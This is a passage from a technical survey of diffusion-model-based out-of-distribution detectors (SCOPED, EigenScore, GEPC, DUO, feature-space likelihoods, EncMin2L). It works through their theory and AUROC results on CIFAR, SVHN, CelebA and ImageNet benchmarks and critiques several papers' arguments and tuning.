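The identity is simplest for noise that doesn't shrink the image, y = x_0 + σε. (Dividing DDPM's x_t by √ᾱ_t gives this form.) Many clean images could have led to the same y, and the ideal denoiser D(y) returns their average, weighted by probability. The posterior covariance, Cov(x_0 | y), describes how far the candidates spread around that average. Its eigenvectors are the directions in which they differ, and its eigenvalues are the variances along those directions. The denoiser's Jacobian, ∂D/∂y, is the matrix that records how each output value responds to each input value. The two are proportional:

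Cov(x_0 | y) = σ² · ∂D/∂y = σ² · ( I + σ² ∇² log p_σ(y) ),

where p_σ is the density of the noisy images. The identity goes back to a 1961 paper by Koichi Miyasawa.

By Bayes' rule, the weight of each candidate x is proportional to p(x) · exp(−‖y − x‖² / 2σ²). Moving y slightly in some direction raises the weight of the candidates in that direction and lowers the weight of the others, which shifts the weighted average. The shift is large if the candidates are far apart and tiny if they are nearly identical.

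If a pixel is −1 or +1 with equal probability and the noise has σ = 1, the ideal denoiser is D(y) = tanh(y), where y is the noisy value. At y = 0 both pixel values are equally likely, so the output is 0, the slope is 1 and the posterior variance is 1. At y = 2 the pixel is almost certainly +1, so the output is 0.96 and the slope and variance are both 0.07.

The trace of the covariance (the sum of its eigenvalues) is the squared error we would expect from the ideal denoiser if the input came from the training distribution. On OOD data, the true error can be larger or smaller. In the running example with two Gaussians, the covariance at noise variance 1 is 0.5 per dimension for every input, so it can't separate the two groups on its own, even though the true error on the OOD data is 0.3125.

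The denoiser's Jacobian for a CIFAR-sized image has over nine million entries, so the detectors never compute all of it. They measure the denoiser's response along a few directions v, either by denoising y + cv and y − cv for a small c and taking the difference, or with a Jacobian-vector product, which is exact and takes about one more pass through the network.

### SCOPED: the score norm divided by the curvature

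MSMA's score norm can be high or low for reasons that have nothing to do with unfamiliar data, such as the noise level. *SCOPED*, published at ICLR 2026, divides the squared norm by the curvature of the log-density:

T(y) = ‖∇ log p_σ(y)‖² / κ(y), where κ(y) = −Tr ∇² log p_σ(y).

The numerator and denominator have equal averages over in-distribution data, a classical result about Fisher information, so T should be close to 1 for a typical image. By the covariance identity, κ = (d − Tr Cov / σ²) / σ² in d dimensions, so the curvature is high where the clean image is nearly certain given the noisy one. SCOPED estimates the trace with Hutchinson's estimator and one random direction.

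In the Gaussian example, the curvature is the same everywhere. At noise variance 1, T averages 1 for in-distribution data, with a standard deviation of 0.026, and 0.625 for the OOD data. SCOPED separates the two because it fits a kernel density estimate to the in-distribution values of T, so it flags unusually low values as well as high ones. DiffPath-1D does the same with its own statistic. Like MSMA, SCOPED misses OOD data whose variance is too high in half of the dimensions and too low in the rest.

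SCOPED computes T at t = 1, where the image has almost no noise, and at t = 300, and keeps the larger of the two anomaly scores. This takes two forward passes and two Jacobian-vector products, or about four function evaluations, which can all run in parallel. SCOPED uses the same network as DiffPath, trained on celebrity faces, so a new in-distribution dataset needs only a new density estimate. Its average AUROC over nine pairs of CIFAR-10, SVHN, CelebA and CIFAR-100 was 0.892, compared with 0.918 for DiffPath and 0.928 for MSMA, which both use ten evaluations.

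The choice of noise level matters more than the average suggests:

| Noise level | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CelebA | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | Average, nine pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | 0.667 | 0.885 | 0.768 | 0.799 |
| t = 200 | 0.964 | 0.280 | 0.756 | 0.850 |
| t = 300 | 0.774 | 0.867 | 0.460 | 0.884 |
| t = 1 and t = 300 | 0.814 | 0.940 | 0.477 | 0.892 |

Between t = 200 and t = 300, the AUROC for faces rises from 0.280 to 0.867, while the AUROC for CIFAR-100 falls from 0.756 to 0.460. The paper chooses t = 300 without OOD data, using a curve of how much signal remains in noisy CIFAR-10 images. That curve does not justify choosing 300 over 200, yet pairing t = 1 with t = 200 would have lowered the average AUROC to 0.844. The average over all 25 combinations of an early and a middle level in the paper's tests was 0.842.

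SCOPED also multiplies T by the sign of the sum of the score's entries. This factor adds one bit of information, which indicates whether making the whole image brighter or darker would make it more probable. The paper presents the factor as correcting an ambiguity, because squaring the score discards its direction while the trace keeps its sign. But the trace doesn't depend on the score's direction, so there is nothing to correct. At the standard noise levels, the factor raises the AUROC for CelebA against CIFAR-10 from 0.602 to 0.924 but lowers the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 from 0.863 to 0.468. The average rises by only 0.022. Because its near-OOD result depends this much on overall brightness, the statistic is probably not detecting unfamiliar objects.

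The statistic did better on data from simulated robots. Its AUROC was 1.000 in each of ten tests that compared recordings from different tasks, or from controllers trained separately on the same task. Results were more mixed on a second benchmark, where training the diffusion model on the most varied recordings did not give the best detector.

### EigenScore: the largest eigenvalues

Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, use only the covariance, and only its largest eigenvalues. They find these by subspace iteration. The method starts with three random directions, measures the denoiser's response along each, makes the three responses perpendicular to each other, and uses them as the next directions. Each round turns them further towards the directions in which the denoiser responds most. An eigenvalue is then

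λ_k ≈ (σ² / 2c) · ‖D(y + c·v_k) − D(y − c·v_k)‖.

The sum of the three eigenvalues, averaged over 20 random noise draws, gives one number for each noise level. EigenScore converts these numbers into Z-scores using in-distribution images and adds them up. A higher total is treated as stronger evidence that an image is OOD. The test is one-sided, so it depends on OOD inputs having larger covariance than in-distribution inputs.

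Shoushtari and colleagues show that the KL divergence between two distributions adds up the extra error of using the wrong denoiser, and conclude that an in-distribution denoiser makes larger errors on OOD data. This doesn't follow, because the theorem compares two denoisers on the same images, while the conclusion compares one denoiser's errors on different images. DiffPath's argument has the same gap. The later decomposition by Javid and colleagues shows that the error on OOD data can be lower. The step from larger error to larger covariance doesn't follow either, since the two are equal only for in-distribution inputs. A figure meant to illustrate the effect also compares two models on the same images, showing larger eigenvalues when a CIFAR-100 model processes faces than when a CelebA model processes the same faces.

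The October 2025 preprint also wrongly states that all eigenvalues approach σ² as the noise grows. In the Gaussian example they are σ² / (1 + σ²), which approaches 1. In general, the covariance approaches that of the training data as a whole, because a very noisy image gives almost no information about which clean image it came from. Javid and colleagues prove this for mixtures of Gaussians. The limit is the same for every input, so the preprint is still right that high noise levels are useless for this signal.

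The detector's published average AUROC over twelve pairs is 0.869, but Shoushtari and colleagues tune the noise levels, and the way of combining the random draws, separately for each pair on validation sets that include 500 OOD images. For CIFAR-100 against CelebA, the tuned version uses only t = 450 and t = 500 and has an AUROC of 0.700. With the same five levels for every pair (t = 100 to 300), the AUROC on this pair falls to 0.448 and the overall average to 0.834. Summing squared denoising errors at those five levels gives an average of 0.652, so the eigenvalues still improve detection considerably.

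The method is strongest on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, a near-OOD pair on which most unsupervised diffusion detectors are close to chance. Its AUROC is 0.869 with the fixed settings and 0.884 with tuning, compared with 0.635 and 0.652 in the reverse direction. It detects house numbers only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.778 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and adding five higher noise levels lowers this to 0.627.

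The main drawback is the amount of computation. With five noise levels, 20 draws, three directions and two passes for each response, each iteration takes 600 function evaluations. Javid and colleagues count 7,000 in total and measure 9.48 seconds per image. Much of this computation may be unnecessary. Using five draws instead of 20 lowered the average AUROC only from 0.834 to 0.832, and using the largest eigenvalue alone gave 0.840, better than the sum of three. If both reductions work together, they would cut the computation about twelvefold.

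### GEPC: consistency under transformations

GEPC, or group-equivariant posterior consistency, is a 2026 detector by Rouzoumka and colleagues. It relies on equivariance, the property that transforming an image and then denoising it gives the same result as denoising it and then transforming it. For a transformation g, such as a mirror reflection, a simple measure of how far a denoiser departs from this is

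‖ g⁻¹ D(g·y) − D(y) ‖²,

which is zero if the two orders agree. The formula expresses the general idea, and a working detector also has to combine several transformations and noise levels.

An ideal denoiser is exactly equivariant to any transformation that leaves the training distribution unchanged. Mirrored photographs are about as common as the originals, so a well-trained CIFAR-10 denoiser should be approximately equivariant to mirroring on familiar inputs. But the network has learned this symmetry only from its training images and may well lose it on other kinds of images. The signal therefore depends on the network's imperfections. The ideal denoiser in the Gaussian example only rescales its input, so the difference is zero for every image and cannot distinguish the two groups.

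GEPC uses only in-distribution data to choose its settings and needs only 16 function evaluations, which took 0.15 seconds per image when Javid and colleagues timed it. In their re-run, its AUROC averaged 0.784 over twelve pairs. It scored 0.935 at detecting faces with a CIFAR-10 model and between 0.933 and 0.953 when CelebA was the training set, but only 0.750 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, 0.582 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and 0.427 for the reverse. These figures may understate GEPC's performance, because Javid and colleagues were testing it as a rival to their own method.

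### Two sheets and the plane between them

Javid and colleagues propose DUO, which combines reconstruction error with a measure of sensitivity. The argument for using both is based on an example in which the error is misleading but the covariance is not.

Suppose the in-distribution data are split equally between two parallel sheets, and the OOD data lie on the plane midway between them. Both groups are distributed the same way along the sheets, so only the position across the sheets can tell them apart. If the sheets are at +1 and −1 and the OOD plane is at 0, this is the earlier example of a pixel with two possible values. The table gives the average squared error and posterior variance of the ideal in-distribution denoiser in the direction across the sheets.

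| Noise σ | Error, in-distribution | Error, OOD | Variance, in-distribution | Variance, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

With little noise, the denoiser moves each input to the nearer sheet. This is right for in-distribution data and wrong for points on the middle plane, so reconstruction error and covariance both rank the OOD data as more unusual. With heavy noise, the sheet can no longer be identified from the input, so the denoiser outputs the average of the two sheets, which is close to the middle plane. This is almost exactly right for the OOD data and wrong for in-distribution data, so the ranking by reconstruction error reverses. The ranking by covariance does not, because each noisy image could have come from either sheet and the sheets are far apart.

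Javid and colleagues prove this. The reconstruction error is lower for OOD data than for in-distribution data when the distance between the sheets is small enough compared with the noise, and higher when the distance is large enough. The total posterior variance is higher for OOD data at every noise level. The same holds for the sum of the K largest eigenvalues, provided that the K-th largest variance along the sheets is smaller than a quarter of the squared distance between them. Otherwise, variation along the sheets fills the sum and leaves out the direction between them, which reveals the OOD data.

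The average variances are in the right order, but they are too close for a single draw of the noise to separate the groups well. At σ = 2 they are 0.83 and 0.80, while the value for one noisy copy of an OOD point varies by about 0.19 from draw to draw. Averaging over infinitely many draws would separate the groups perfectly in this model, but Javid and colleagues find that extra draws hardly help on real images, where most of the variation comes from differences between the images themselves.

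The theorem also places the OOD data at 0, where the denoiser is most uncertain about which sheet an input belongs to. A point at 5, on the far side of one sheet, is clearly closer to that sheet than to the other, so at σ = 1 its average posterior variance is about 0.001, compared with 0.45 for in-distribution data. A detector that flags high covariance would rank it as extremely normal. Reconstruction error would detect it, because the denoiser moves the point from 5 to about 1. Each measure detects a case that the other misses, and the two cases together are a better argument for combining the measures than either case alone.

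The group also tested mixtures of four Gaussian clusters in 16 dimensions, with the OOD data centred between them. As each cluster varied in more directions, the AUROC of the reconstruction error fell from about 0.61 to 0.30, while the AUROC of the covariance eigenvalues stayed near 0.72.

### DUO: sensitivity inside the network

EigenScore measures sensitivity at the denoiser's output, where the covariance identity applies. DUO measures it at an intermediate layer. In the two-sheet model, a network could compute the probability that the input came from the upper sheet and use it to place the output. That probability changes fastest near the middle plane, where OOD inputs are most common. When the sheets are well separated, the final layers can flatten the output's response to this change with almost no effect on the training loss, because in-distribution inputs rarely land there. Sensitivity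 near the plane is then unusual at the intermediate layer but not at the output.

Results from trained networks fit this account. For both CIFAR models tested on SVHN, sensitivity at intermediate layers was higher on house numbers than on in-distribution images, but at the output it was almost the same or lower. The covariance identity therefore motivates DUO but doesn't explain its results, because an intermediate layer isn't guaranteed to encode the posterior. Javid and colleagues acknowledge that the theory can't determine which layer to use.

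To measure sensitivity, DUO adds noise to the image and disturbs the result along 32 random directions v_j of length 1. The response of the layer's activations φ in each direction is

r_j = ( φ(y + δ·v_j) − φ(y − δ·v_j) ) / 2δ, with δ = 0.1.

The sensitivity is the sum of the three largest eigenvalues of the 32 × 32 matrix of products r_i · r_j, so it is high when the responses are strong and concentrated in a few directions. Unlike EigenScore, DUO doesn't search for the strongest directions but samples at random, which is why it is so much cheaper. The final score is

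S = γ · z_R + (1 − γ) · z_J,

where z_R is the standardised reconstruction error after one denoising pass at each of five noise levels, z_J is the standardised sensitivity, and γ sets the balance.

All settings come from 500 held-out in-distribution images:

1. For the layer, DUO makes rotated and flipped copies of these images and picks the layer whose sensitivity best separates the copies from the originals.
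2. For the noise levels, it keeps the three of five candidates (t = 10 to 150) at which sensitivity varies least among the originals, relative to its mean.
3. For γ, it measures how far each score shifts on the transformed copies and how the two scores correlate on the originals, and computes the best weight from a formula.

Rotated copies stand in for OOD images, as in Projection Regret, with the same weakness on satellite photographs. For CIFAR-10, the copies raise sensitivity by 2.63 standard deviations and reconstruction error by 0.44, and the correlation between the two scores is −0.10. The formula gives γ = 0.21, so sensitivity dominates. For CelebA, the two shifts are almost equal and γ is 0.51.

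Measuring sensitivity takes 64 evaluations at each of three noise levels, and the five reconstructions take one each, for a total of 197. On one A100 GPU, DUO takes 0.28 seconds per image, compared with 9.48 seconds for EigenScore.

### DUO's results

The table shows the AUROC of each of DUO's two parts, of the combination, and of EigenScore in the same test.

| Pair | Reconstruction only | Sensitivity only | DUO | EigenScore |
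|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA against CIFAR-10 | 0.996 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.965 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-100 | 0.993 | 0.978 | 1.000 | 0.944 |
| CelebA against SVHN | 0.558 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.888 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.601 | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.880 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.148 | 0.988 | 0.986 | 0.810 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.827 | 0.800 | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 0.524 | 0.633 | 0.657 | 0.642 |
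| CIFAR-100 against CelebA | 0.697 | 0.501 | 0.544 | 0.427 |
| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | 0.122 | 0.899 | 0.839 | 0.661 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.993 | 0.861 | 0.995 | 0.992 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-100 | 0.994 | 0.866 | 0.994 | 0.982 |
| SVHN against CelebA | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| Average | 0.704 | 0.856 | 0.897 | 0.838 |

Sensitivity separates SVHN house numbers from CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly, without an outside network such as the one behind LPIPS. Pixel error is strongly inverted on this pair, with lower errors on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. Sensitivity is weaker when SVHN is the training set, but reconstruction error compensates there. For CIFAR-100 against SVHN, adding the inverted reconstruction error lowers the result from 0.899 to 0.839. An equal weighting for every dataset would have averaged 0.887, so the formula for γ adds only 0.010.

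The EigenScore average of 0.838 is lower than its published 0.869 but close to the 0.834 that Shoushtari and colleagues report for fixed settings. The 0.838 figure is the fairer one to compare with DUO, which also uses no OOD images. When Javid and colleagues chose DUO's layer and noise levels using one other OOD dataset, its average rose to 0.920, and its result for CIFAR-100 against CelebA rose from 0.544 to 0.769. But the settings for that model were chosen using CelebA, so this pair shows only what better settings could achieve.

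The near-OOD result is 0.876 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, but only 0.657 for the reverse. EigenScore and Projection Regret show the same asymmetry, probably because a model trained on CIFAR-100's varied classes already covers most CIFAR-10 images. The lower figure is probably more relevant for a detector used with a classifier that has many categories.

On four near-OOD pairs, including those with Tiny ImageNet, DUO averages 0.835 and EigenScore 0.794. On the two CIFAR pairs alone, the averages are 0.767 and 0.761, so DUO's lead comes almost entirely from Tiny ImageNet. Traces of resizing may account for part of that lead, because Tiny ImageNet images have to be shrunk to 32 × 32, and DiffPath reaches 0.99 on them despite being near chance on the CIFAR pairs.

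DUO scored higher on larger images. With a model trained on 256 × 256 portraits, it reached an AUROC of 0.999 against both animal faces and microscope images, though both differ obviously from portraits. With a model trained on ImageNet at 64 × 64, it reached 0.952 against SVHN and 0.813 against Textures. On recordings of simulated robots, it detected random behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.997 but barely separated recordings of similar quality, at 0.513 to 0.579.

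All these comparisons come from the group that built DUO, and its strongest rival, EigenScore, shares an author with DUO. Both detectors ran on diffusion models trained with the same recipe, and no independent group has yet confirmed their results on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. DUO is "training-free" only in the sense that it trains nothing beyond the diffusion model. Unlike SCOPED and DiffPath, it needs a diffusion model of the in-distribution data, which is a serious obstacle when those data are scarce.

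## Diffusion likelihoods of learned features instead of pixels

Reconstruction detectors identify house numbers as OOD mainly because LPIPS compares the images through a pretrained network. A pretrained network can also encode each image as a feature vector, so that the diffusion model learns the density of these vectors instead of the pixel values. Ding and colleagues argue that likelihood works as a detection score in such a space and that its failure comes from using pixels. Feature likelihood does remove the inversion on house numbers. In one test of CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it reached an AUROC of 0.933, compared with 0.091 for pixel likelihood. With most encoders, however, a nearest-neighbour search over the same features detects OOD images better than the diffusion model.

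### A diffusion model trained on features

The method of Ding and colleagues has three steps:

1. run the in-distribution training images through an existing encoder and keep the output of its last hidden layer, which has 768 to 2,560 entries for the general-purpose encoders they use;
2. train a diffusion model on these vectors;
3. for a new image, compute the features and their log-likelihood with the probability-flow ODE, and flag the image if the value is low.

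The method doesn't need a decoder to turn features back into images, because it never generates anything. The denoiser is a fully connected network that trains in about 12 minutes on one graphics card and then scores 1,500 feature vectors per second. If the encoder is a classifier, a second version of the method also gives the predicted class to the diffusion model, which then computes the likelihood of the features given that class.

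The entropy identity gives a possible reason why this might avoid the inversion. It applies to features as well as pixels, so OOD images get the higher likelihood if their features vary much less than those of the in-distribution images. But a classifier learns to map the images of each class to a tight cluster, so the in-distribution features vary less. Unfamiliar images probably scatter between the clusters, and then both terms of the identity help detection.

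### Nine encoders on ImageNet

Ding and colleagues used ImageNet-1K, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, as the in-distribution set. The four OOD sets were OpenImage-O (varied photographs), Textures, iNaturalist (plants and animals) and ImageNet-O, which they count as near-OOD. They used six encoders trained on labelled images and three trained without labels (MAE, DINO and DINOv2).

The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four OOD sets. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from an image's features to those of its 50th-nearest training image. ViM combines a classifier's outputs with a measure of how far the features lie outside their main directions of variation.

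| Encoder | Diffusion likelihood | Nearest neighbours | Diffusion likelihood given the class | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.952 | 0.925 | 0.964 | 0.962 |
| Swin | 0.916 | 0.922 | 0.920 | 0.941 |
| DeiT | 0.829 | 0.855 | 0.838 | 0.853 |
| RepVGG | 0.820 | 0.878 | 0.834 | 0.878 |
| ResNet-50d | 0.832 | 0.897 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| BiT | 0.817 | 0.852 | 0.828 | 0.909 |
| MAE | 0.638 | 0.666 | – | – |
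| DINO | 0.872 | 0.873 | – | – |
| DINOv2 | 0.932 | 0.931 | – | – |

The paper's main claims are based on its ViT results. With the ViT encoder, the diffusion likelihood is the best of the label-free methods, and the version that uses the predicted class narrowly beats all nine classifier-based detectors in the comparison. The paper reports a lead of 4.11 percentage points for the diffusion likelihood over the next-best label-free method, but that figure is for OpenImage-O alone, and the average lead is 2.25 points.

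But nearest neighbours beat the diffusion likelihood on the other five supervised encoders and on two of the three self-supervised ones, and ViM beats the class-conditional version on all five of those supervised encoders. The diffusion likelihood averages 0.861 over the six supervised encoders, compared with 0.888 for nearest neighbours. The comparison may favour nearest neighbours a little, because Ding and colleagues picked the best of ten neighbour counts but kept the diffusion model's settings the same for every encoder.

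The diffusion model falls furthest behind nearest neighbours on the three convolutional networks, RepVGG, ResNet-50d and BiT. Their features have more than 2,000 dimensions, which may require a larger denoiser. The features also come from a layer that sets all negative values to zero, which makes their distribution lopsided.

The choice of encoder matters more than the choice of detector, and a poor encoder can bring the inversion back. With MAE's features, all three label-free detectors score below 0.5 on iNaturalist, including the diffusion likelihood (0.414) and nearest neighbours (0.480). The encoder also mattered more on microscope images, where Ding and colleagues treated healthy tissue as in-distribution and tumours as OOD. The diffusion likelihood scored 0.894 with an encoder trained on tissue images and 0.613 with DINO, which was trained on everyday photographs. Nearest neighbours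 scored 0.884 and 0.608 with the same encoders.

In one experiment, many diffusion models with different depths, learning rates and training times were trained on DINOv2 features. The models that gave in-distribution features a higher likelihood also detected OOD images better, which supports the claim that likelihood itself is useful in this feature space. In pixel space, a better fit had not improved detection.

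### When low likelihood is the optimal test

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ask when likelihood should work at all. Let p be the density of the in-distribution data and q that of the OOD data. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, the best possible detection score is the ratio

r(x) = q(x) / p(x).

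Flagging inputs with a high ratio r(x) = q(x) / p(x) of OOD density to in-distribution density catches the largest share of OOD inputs at every false-alarm rate, and so gives the highest possible AUROC. If q equals a constant c wherever p is positive, then r(x) = c / p(x), and inputs with lower likelihood have higher ratios. Likelihood is therefore the optimal detector if the OOD data are uniformly distributed over the region where in-distribution data occur. This theorem builds on a result by Christopher Bishop from the 1990s.

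Uniformity is sufficient but not necessary, because likelihood is optimal whenever the ratio r falls as p rises. In the Gaussian example, this also holds for OOD data with twice the spread of the in-distribution data. For OOD data with half the spread, r is highest where p is highest, so flagging low likelihoods gives the worst possible ranking.

The theorem gives no reason to prefer features to pixels. Uniformly distributed pixel values are random noise, which a pixel likelihood already detects perfectly, as Choi and colleagues found with Glow. But images of house numbers are far from uniform in pixel space. Whether OOD images are closer to uniform in a feature space depends on the encoder and the images, and nobody can check this without knowing the OOD data.

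Järve and colleagues conjecture that a space can always be transformed so that the OOD data become uniform, and leave the proof to future work. This is plausible for a single well-behaved q, but it doesn't help build a detector. In the transformed space, the in-distribution density is p/q up to a constant, so thresholding it is the same as thresholding the ratio r. Finding the transformation requires knowing q, and a different OOD set would need a different transformation.

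### Diffusion against simpler densities on the same features

Järve and colleagues then tested densities on features from ResNet-18 classifiers, each trained with labels on the in-distribution set. These have 512 entries per image. The density model was a variational diffusion model (VDM), chosen because it fits densities well. They computed three detection scores from it:

- the exact log-likelihood from the ODE;
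- the Gaussian log-density of the point where the ODE ends, without the stretching term;
- a top-5 diffusion loss, which measures the denoising error under the strongest noise once for each of the classifier's five most probable classes and checks whether one class fits much better than the others.

The table gives AUROCs on the OpenOOD benchmark for near-OOD sets and for far-OOD sets, whose content is clearly different from the in-distribution data. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The last row gives the best result in each column among six leading detectors, including nearest neighbours, that use the same classifier.

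| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact diffusion likelihood | 0.873 | 0.917 | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.522 | 0.638 |
| End-point density | 0.894 | 0.925 | 0.759 | 0.781 | 0.591 | 0.711 |
| Top-5 diffusion loss | 0.877 | 0.904 | 0.795 | 0.768 | 0.809 | 0.857 |
| Single Gaussian | 0.692 | 0.754 | 0.705 | 0.672 | 0.709 | 0.772 |
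| Gaussian mixture | 0.629 | 0.648 | 0.636 | 0.751 | 0.649 | 0.658 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.596 | 0.608 | 0.553 | 0.553 | 0.507 | 0.508 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 | 0.816 | 0.932 |
| Best of six detectors | 0.906 | 0.935 | 0.811 | 0.829 | 0.837 | 0.939 |

The four rows below the diffusion scores are for simpler methods used in place of the diffusion model. On the two CIFAR datasets, the diffusion likelihood is much better than the other densities, so a good density model is useful. On ImageNet-200 it is worse than a single Gaussian that ignores all correlations between features. Järve and colleagues suspect that their network was too small for 200 classes or needed longer training. Nearest neighbours beat all three diffusion scores in every column and need no training, whereas the diffusion model took over three hours to train on each CIFAR dataset and almost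 19 hours on ImageNet-200.

The three simple densities are also weak baselines. The Gaussian and the mixture use only diagonal covariances, and kernel density estimates are known to work badly in hundreds of dimensions. RMDS, one of the six detectors, is a better parametric baseline. It measures distances to Gaussians fitted to each class, and it beats the exact likelihood in all six columns, though only by 0.005 on CIFAR-10's far-OOD sets.

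The theorem is about the exact density, but on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200 the end-point density does better. Järve and colleagues observe that diffusion models learn the noisier levels first, so the end point separates the datasets earlier in training than the full likelihood does. An error in the calculation could also contribute. With the paper's definition of the diffusion coefficient g(t), the ODE should contain g(t)², but the printed equation for the VDM contains g(t). If the code has the same error, both likelihood scores are wrong.

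The group concludes that densities in feature space are mostly comparable to the leading detectors. That is fair for CIFAR-10, but not for ImageNet-200.

### EncMin2L: three encoders with different blind spots

*Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* introduced the diffusion detector EncMin2L in May 2026. Because results depend on the encoder, EncMin2L uses three: DINOv2, a ResNet-50, and CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. For each encoder, it trains one diffusion model on the raw features and another on standardised features.

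To combine the six likelihoods, EncMin2L converts each into a p-value, the share of held-out in-distribution images with an equal or lower likelihood. It takes the smaller of the two p-values for each encoder and then the smallest of the three results. The smallest of several p-values tends to be low even for in-distribution images, so EncMin2L recalibrates the values after the first step and sets the final threshold on held-out in-distribution images.

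The paper tests four kinds of shift with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set. CIFAR-10C contains CIFAR-10 images with 15 types of corruption. The first three rows show results for the best single diffusion model for each encoder, and the last three show results for nearest neighbours on the same features.

| Detector | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10C | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, CLIP | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 | 1.000 |
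| Diffusion, DINOv2 | 0.868 | 0.964 | 0.569 | 1.000 |
| Diffusion, ResNet-50 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 | 0.999 |
| EncMin2L | 0.951 | 0.942 | 0.963 | 0.999 |
| Nearest neighbours, CLIP | 0.930 | 0.911 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| Nearest neighbours, DINOv2 | 0.978 | 0.976 | 0.867 | 1.000 |
| Nearest neighbours, ResNet-50 | 0.970 | 0.775 | 0.936 | 0.990 |

Each encoder alone detects some shift poorly, but EncMin2L combines all three and is the only detector in the paper with an AUROC of at least 0.94 on every shift. Removing any one encoder lowers the AUROC by 0.11 to 0.13 on the shift that encoder handles best. A single diffusion model trained on the features of all three encoders needs 2.3 times as many parameters and scores lower on SVHN (0.927) and CIFAR-100 (0.895), though slightly higher on CIFAR-10C (0.973).

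The paper proves that the combination detects at least as many OOD images as the best single encoder, but the proof compares them at the same p-value threshold. With three independent encoders, a threshold of 0.05 on the smallest p-value would reject about 14% of normal images. Keeping the false-alarm rate at 5% requires lowering the threshold to about 0.017, so an image whose smallest p-value is 0.03 is no longer flagged. This loss of sensitivity comes with covering several shifts, and it is visible in the table, where the best single encoder beats EncMin2L on each shift. The paper nevertheless states at one point that EncMin2L outperforms every individual encoder on all four benchmarks.

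It also proposes a way to predict an encoder's strengths without OOD data. Blurring in-distribution images and adding noise lowers their likelihood, and ranking the six diffusion models by the size of the drop gave the same order as ranking them by AUROC on CIFAR-10C. A similar measure for CIFAR-100, based on how strongly the likelihood depends on an image's class, had a rank correlation of 0.77 with AUROC, which is weak evidence with only six models.

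The near-perfect results on Textures could be due to differences in blur, and the paper doesn't describe a check for this. EncMin2L enlarges CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels, which blurs them. Texture photographs start out larger, so unless they were first shrunk to 32 × 32, the encoders could separate the two sets by blur, as happened in the first version of DiffPath.

With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution set, EncMin2L drops to 0.806 on SVHN and 0.892 on CIFAR-10. Nearest neighbours on DINOv2 features reach 0.881 and 0.930.

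### What the encoder contributes

On SVHN, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10C, nearest neighbours beat the diffusion model in seven of the nine encoder-shift pairs in the table above. The largest gap is 0.298, for DINOv2 on CIFAR-10C. The diffusion model clearly wins for CLIP on SVHN and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10C. EncMin2L's advantage could therefore come from combining encoders rather than from diffusion. Combining the three nearest-neighbour scores in the same way would test this, but the paper doesn't include that experiment.

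The encoders also learned from images outside the in-distribution set. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images, which very probably included most of the things in CIFAR-100. ImageNet-O contains photographs from categories that are in the full ImageNet collection but not in ImageNet-1K. Ding and colleagues list ImageNet-21K, a version of the full collection, as the training data of all six supervised encoders, so these encoders may have learned the OOD categories with labels. The results therefore don't show how well a model trained only on the in-distribution data can detect unfamiliar images. The detectors are no less useful for this, since anyone can download the encoders.

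Järve and colleagues come closer to such a test because they trained their ResNet-18 only on the in-distribution set, though with labels. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, their exact likelihood reached 0.865, slightly below the 0.876 of DUO, which works on pixels without labels or a pretrained encoder. In the reverse direction, their likelihood reached 0.731 and DUO 0.657. DINOv2 features with nearest neighbours reach 0.976 and 0.930 on these two tests, so most of the gain on near-OOD images comes from broad pretraining.

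### Scoring a prediction together with its input

A detector often has to protect a second model, and an unusual input isn't always one that this model gets wrong. Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, address this for scientific models, such as one that predicts how a fluid will move. They model the raw data, without an encoder, but add the second model's output. Their diffusion model learns the joint density of inputs x and correct outputs y. At test time, the scientific model makes its prediction y_pred, and the detection score is the ODE log-likelihood

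log p(x, y_pred) = log p(x) + log p(y_pred | x).

The second term matters when some inputs are harder to predict from than others. In a small example, x is evenly spread between −1 and 1, and y is a slow sine wave for negative x and a very fast one for positive x. p(x) is the same in both halves, but a small network fits only the slow one. The diffusion model concentrates its density along the slow curve but spreads it over the whole area the fast curve covers. The joint density is therefore lower where the network predicts badly.

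In the larger tests, AUROC measured how well the score separated large prediction errors from small ones, not one dataset from another. It was 0.936 for the wave equation, 0.999 and 0.992 for two fluid-flow datasets, 0.992 for satellite humidity data and 0.808 for brain-tumour segmentation, an average of 0.945. Score norms and path statistics like DiffPath's, computed from the same joint model, averaged 0.906 to 0.927. A humidity model trained on South America forecast well there but poorly for Africa and Asia, and the score flagged all the African and Asian samples.

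On a mixture of fluid datasets, the likelihood of the input alone had no visible relation to the error. The dataset with the highest input likelihood had large errors.

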